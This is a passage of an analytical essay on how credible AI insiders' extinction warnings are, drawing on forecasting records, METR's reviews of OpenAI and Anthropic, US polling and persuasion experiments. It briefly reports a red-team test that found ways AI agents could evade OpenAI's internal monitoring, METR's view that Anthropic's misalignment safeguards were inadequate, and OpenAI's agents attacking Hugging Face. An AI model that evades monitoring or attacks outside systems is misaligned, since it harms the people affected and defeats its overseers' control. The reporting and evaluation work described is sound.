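The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about the future. This makes it less likely that employees expect more simply because they know of abilities the public has not noticed. They may have seen from the inside how fast the models are improving, or they may have joined Anthropic because they already expected rapid progress.

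Earlier forecasts are a better test of accuracy, and insiders' record is mixed. In 2016 Hinton, then working at Google, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists long after those five years, and Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of reading images.

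In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later this was not true of programmers in general, but by June 2026 Anthropic was reporting that its models wrote the large majority of the code it added to its own software. Amodei got the date wrong, at least outside his own company, but was much closer to right about the direction.

In "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario published in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo anticipated limits on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason step by step before answering. He published it before he joined OpenAI, so it shows that he is a good forecaster, not that access to a company's secrets improves forecasting.

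Experts have also been too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, to forecast many developments, including whether AI would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the chance at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

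These forecasts were all about what AI would be able to do and how people would use it. Someone who got them right deserves more trust about AI's power. It is less clear that they deserve more trust about extinction, which also depends on what goals AI systems would have, how people would respond and whether humanity could survive the first serious failures. The Forecasting Research Institute found little relationship between how accurate people were about near-term events and how likely they thought extinction was. Nobody has a record of correct predictions about extinction, and long-range forecasters rarely find out in time whether their methods work.

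### What outside reviewers can check

When nobody can check what insiders say, one remedy is to give outsiders access. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published several reviews based on unusual access to AI companies.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes a three-week test of how OpenAI watched the AI agents it used internally. The two researchers who ran the test, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also learned that when testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026). Without anyone having to resign, the outside researchers established facts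 that the public would otherwise have had to learn from someone like Coxon.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was right, though mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

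That fits quite well with what Coxon and Hubinger had said. They were worried about more capable models and about safety methods that were not ready for them. Neither claimed that current models were about to kill anyone. If the risk is low mainly because the models are still limited, it may not stay low as they improve.

Readers of these reviews still have to take some of the findings on trust. METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but the public version leaves out some of the examples that led it to think so. The problem was greater in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published in November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with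 the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster.

The redactions may be justified, since a company worried about a race has a reason not to publish ways of speeding it up. They also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. Either way, outsiders now rely on METR's judgment of evidence they can't see. METR gains less than Anthropic from a high share price, and it has contradicted the company, saying that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. But METR depends on AI companies for access, and its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. People worried about AI are also more likely to want a job evaluating its dangers, so self-selection affects reviewers as well as employees.

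More access could reduce this reliance, for instance if several reviewers with different views of AI examined the same unredacted evidence. Access would help most with claims about present conditions, such as whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence or how much of its research AI already does. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% depends on systems that do not exist yet, so METR could not confirm it even by reading every document at Anthropic.

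## How audiences choose between the accounts

Many people have an opinion about whether AI company leaders mean what they say, though most will never read METR's reviews of those companies. Public First, a London polling firm that shares its name with the American political network, questioned 2,064 US adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, 2026, about a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation. About half said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Another 26% said the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products appear more powerful or important, and the remaining quarter or so gave neither answer.

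The marketing answer matches the version of the advertising charge in which the warnings are intended as advertising. Anyone who thinks a warning can be sincere and still help sales would have had trouble choosing between the two answers. The question also didn't cover whether the leaders were right.

Politico asked separately about the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Of the respondents, 17% called it "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* gives the total for these three answers as 63%, which other outlets rounded up to two-thirds. Only 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. Landymore (2026) concludes in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying".

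The figures don't quite show that. If 63% saw at least a moderate risk and about half called the leaders sincere, then at least about 13% saw the risk without calling the leaders sincere. People may also have become afraid for other reasons. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who brought up the film *Terminator*.

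The fear also predates the warnings of September 2026. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, cautions against treating the majority view as a good guide to reality.

### Sharing the fear and distrusting the source

People can think someone is sincere without trusting them. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University Poll published on September 30, 2026, found that 74% of US adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. The poll also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

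Those two groups, at 73% and 74% of American adults, add up to 147%, so at least 47% were both worried about human survival and distrustful of the people who run AI companies. It is reasonable to hold both views, because someone who believes a company's warning that it might lose control of its product has a new reason to distrust the company.

Some concern about survival is a fear of people misusing AI rather than of AI going rogue. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

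Americans don't trust businesses in general much more than they trust the leaders of AI companies. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% said they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Of the political groups, Republicans trusted businesses most, at 35%, but their trust had also fallen the most.

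*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used a national panel of US adults to compare opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents rated AI scientists lowest, mainly because they doubted that AI scientists were prudent. However, opinions of AI scientists were less political than opinions of climate scientists.

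In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one in five adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The others named university researchers, international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists as sources they trusted. People who knew little about what AI can do were more likely to rely on AI companies for guidance. The institute campaigns for limits on AI and would benefit if people trusted nonprofits more than companies, so an independent pollster should repeat the question.

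### Why the polls give different figures

Several polls in autumn 2026 covered similar subjects but produced very different percentages. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center, surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28.

| Subject | Pollster | Answers offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI | Politico | Pause, because AI is "good enough"; or continue, for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
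| Pace of AI | Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options for what companies should do | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
| Pace of AI | AP-NORC | Too fast, about right, too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Harm and good | Quinnipiac University Poll | More harm or more good in people's daily lives | 53% harm, 34% good |
| Harm and good | Gallup | More harm, more good, or equal amounts, for society | 39% harm, 9% good, 52% equal |

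Politico found much more support for a pause than Quinnipiac found for stopping, but Quinnipiac also let people choose to slow down, and 47% did. If the two samples had identical opinions and everyone who wanted to stop would also choose a pause, Politico's 48% would require only 18 of those 47 percentage points to move to a pause when slowing down was not an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it, which fits Quinnipiac's result.

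AP-NORC asked people to judge how fast AI is moving now, not what should be done about it. Someone could think AI is moving too fast and still oppose slowing it, for instance because of China. Campaigners therefore can't cite the 64% as majority support for a pause. Nor does Politico's 31% prove, as a promoter might claim, that everyone else wants to stop.

The figures on harm differ largely because Gallup offered a middle answer, which 52% chose. With only two choices, many of these people would have had to pick a side or decline to answer. The polls also asked about different things, Quinnipiac about daily life and Gallup about society. Some people might think AI is useful at home but bad for the country, or the reverse.

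The polls also used different methods. Politico's respondents answered online, while AP-NORC drew its sample from a panel designed to represent the US population. The margins of error, 2.2 percentage points for Politico and 2.9 for AP-NORC, are far too small to explain these gaps.

Timing probably matters less than one might expect. Quinnipiac's figures on whether AI does harm or good in daily life had hardly changed since March, despite September's warnings. Opinions about extinction may have changed more, but nobody can tell by comparing different pollsters' questions.

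Party differences also depend on the question. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. The two groups were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain. They disagreed more about a pause, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favored.

The gap between the parties was wider when the question was less specific. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. "Risks" can include lost jobs, pollution and the power of large companies, and some of these issues, unlike extinction, divided the parties before ChatGPT. In AP-NORC's poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to stress environmental harm, but most people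 in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

### Why belief seldom becomes a priority

A person who believes a warning may still do nothing about it. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that in a poll of 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

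A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues, and only about 2% thought it likely and did. So roughly 7% of voters who expected extinction (2 in 27) treated AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 in 73). Rounding makes both percentages approximate, but believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made hardly any difference to how people ranked it.

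"Don't care" is too strong, because a voter can care about something they rank third. It's also possible that some people say extinction is likely to express dislike of AI, without having estimated the odds, and that others expect it long after their own lifetime. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives.

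Voters may also see no way to act on their fear. Theusch told Ortutay and Sanders, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". About four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Republicans and Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. People who think the parties are equally bad on an issue have little reason to choose between them based on it, however serious they think it is.

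The wording of questions about priorities also makes a large difference. In 2023, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not have to give up another priority to do so, as they would if asked to name two top issues. People will quote the first kind of question to show that the public demands action, and the second to show that it doesn't.

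AI was already becoming more important to voters before that summer. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people in January and found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had gained more importance over the previous year than any other. The Argument also ran its poll before news broke of the July attack on Hugging Face, so the share of voters who put AI first may have grown since.

Nearer harms move people more easily. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages with 1,063 respondents and found that extinction was the least effective theme and that jobs and children were the most effective. Marshall thinks data centers arouse even more opposition than extinction does, for separate reasons. A data center has an address and a planned opening date, and residents can ask a local official to refuse it.

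### Changing the messenger

Polls can show that people distrust AI executives, but not how much that distrust weakens a warning. Measuring that effect requires an experiment that gives different people the same claim from different speakers, or with different information about a speaker's motives.

Ralph Barnes and colleagues ran two experiments, published in 2018, with 439 college students and 199 other adults. Participants read scientific claims, each paired with an attack on the research, on the scientist or on both. Alleging that the scientist had a conflict of interest lowered participants' opinion of a claim about as much as criticizing the evidence did, and about as much as alleging fraud.

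A conflict of interest makes bias possible, whereas fraud means the scientist has deceived people, so a careful reader would normally treat the two very differently. The result suggests that arguments about motive could be very effective against warnings about AI, even when they don't address the evidence. But participants knew only what the researchers told them about these scientists, while most people already have some opinion of Elon Musk or Sam Altman.

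Speakers can also be more persuasive when they argue against their own interests. In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an interview in which either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor discussed how much power the courts should have. The criminal was ineffective when he argued for weaker courts, but about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. An AI executive's warning could also be more persuasive if listeners thought it would hurt the executive's business, but the 26% who told Politico that such warnings are marketing think they help it.

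Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes message tests with focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. The researchers held the first round on July 28 and 29, 2026, and the second on August 13 and 20.

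In the first round, the script gave warnings from Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They no longer saw talk of catastrophe as implausible fearmongering.

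This fits the idea that evidence people can check is less vulnerable to doubts about motive than an executive's word. The support is weak, though, because the researchers also changed other things. The second script dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanizing, and acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. The researchers did not randomly assign participants to the two scripts, and focus groups are too small to represent all conservatives or liberals. Engagious was also looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, so its findings are closer to campaign advice than to a neutral study.

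Engagious also tested an optimistic script. Participants doubted many of its claims about health, longevity, food and the economy, and did not accept that AI would solve the energy problems it creates. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar reaction to Marc Andreessen's statement that AI is quite possibly the best thing our civilization has ever created and that developing it is a moral obligation. Only 32% of American voters agreed, 31% disagreed, and more than a third did neither. A statement that AI undermines the working man and installs a rich elite was one of the two most popular in the survey. The statements came from different speakers and made different claims, so comparing them can't show how much the speakers' identities mattered.

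Zhang (2026), in *Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an online experiment that varied the source of a warning about AI. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each looked for 40 seconds at a mock post about an AI risk on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The post came from one of six sources: an AI system, scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media or a popular science commentator. Half the participants read about a visible risk and half about an invisible one. They rated the information's credibility and their fear of AI, and they rated their trust in AI and in science both before and after seeing the post.

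With about 106 people for each source, the experiment could detect a moderate difference between two sources, such as scientists and AI companies, but might miss a small one. Scientists and companies also differ in both expertise and what they gain. Researchers could isolate the effect of a motive by attributing one warning to the same AI executive for all participants and telling a random half how many shares the executive owns.

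### What a talk or an article can change

Audiences can also hear an argument at length and judge it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who attended a book event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions afterward.

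About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming companies continued largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 54 kept the same answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
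|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their minds most and gained the most confidence in their answers. This may be because the arguments were new to them, while people who already knew the arguments had less to learn, or because newcomers were easier to sway. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The fall in confidence among experts came from only two people.

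The audience was far from typical. Before the talk, its median answer was the 40% to 60% range, whereas the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put the risk at 5%. People who choose to attend a talk based on a book with such a title are probably receptive to its argument. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Soares is also an author of the study, and its result is good news for his institute. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits.

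Experts proved hard to move in another study. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed about 1,090 people who worked in AI or had published on it, and 111 took part. Each was randomly assigned one of four short readings:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook, on the difficulty of giving AI the right aims
- Bill Joy's warning about several dangerous technologies, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"
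- a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention extinction and served as a comparison

Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading. Agreement with that statement fell slightly, but none of the readings had a statistically significant effect. Participants responded best to Russell's excerpt. It differed from Aschenbrenner's text most obviously in style and authorship, so the survey is no evidence that an insider's name helps or hurts.

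The null result doesn't show that experts can't be persuaded. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each reading, so Field could have missed a small or moderate effect. The newcomers at Harvard also had more than an hour of discussion, while Field's participants had less than five minutes of reading. Even short texts can have some effect on ordinary readers, since five headlines raised concern about catastrophe in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

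Some of the experts explained what they disliked about the readings. One complained of naive extrapolation from a graph, and another saw no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". They objected to the arguments rather than the authors' motives, though Field published only a selection of the comments.

Many of these experts held views that don't fit the usual labels. Before the readings, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. They presumably thought the risk was smaller than people say but still large enough to work on.

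### Officials as an audience

Officials have to consider how a warning will affect voters and markets as well as whether it is true. While David Sacks was still the White House's adviser on AI, he complained that AI companies' chief executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*. In October 2026, Axios summed up the reaction in the capital with the headline "Washington's message to AI execs: Please shut up".

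Neither remark is an argument that the warnings are false. An official may want executives to be quiet because the official thinks the danger is imaginary, or because frightened voters could demand laws the official opposes. If officials persuaded executives to stop warning the public, the executives' silence would be weaker evidence that they saw no danger.

Sacks's complaint is somewhat at odds with his charge of regulatory capture, since warnings that turn people against AI hurt the companies that issue them. Both could be true if public anger led to rules that large companies could tolerate but small ones could not. But several AI chief executives privately told Axios that they were nervous about a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election, and a company is unlikely to want its lobbying to produce such a movement.

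Axios points out that a message that appeals to investors and large customers may frighten consumers. An executive who speaks mainly to investors could therefore alarm the public without meaning to.

Competition with China, Trump's reason for resisting a slowdown, matters less to the public than human control of AI. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos finding that most voters also thought Congress was taking the risks too lightly and wanted new regulations.

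An official can ignore a majority like this fairly safely as long as few people vote on the issue. The companies and investors who lobby on AI care about it intensely and can call the president, as several did before he postponed his order in May. Most voters agree with the members of Congress who want stricter rules, but few will reward them for it.

### Other countries

Fear of AI is much stronger in the United States than in some other countries. Axios cites a 2025 Stanford report in which more than 80% of people in China were optimistic about AI, compared with 39% of Americans. Jensen Huang has said this difference in trust is helping China innovate faster.

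The comparison has three weaknesses. Its figures come from an Ipsos survey question about whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, not about extinction. People who answer online surveys in China tend to be more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes.

A larger Chinese survey suggests that optimism and worry can coexist. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) draws on a nationally representative sample of 10,294 adults to argue that people can trust AI without becoming less aware of its risks, which it calls "vigilant trust". Quinnipiac found almost the reverse in the United States, where many people fear the technology and distrust those who run it.

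Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies, even though many people expect it to transform work. Where voters have not yet divided along party lines over AI, a politician's endorsement is less useful to them in deciding which account to believe than it is on immigration or taxes.
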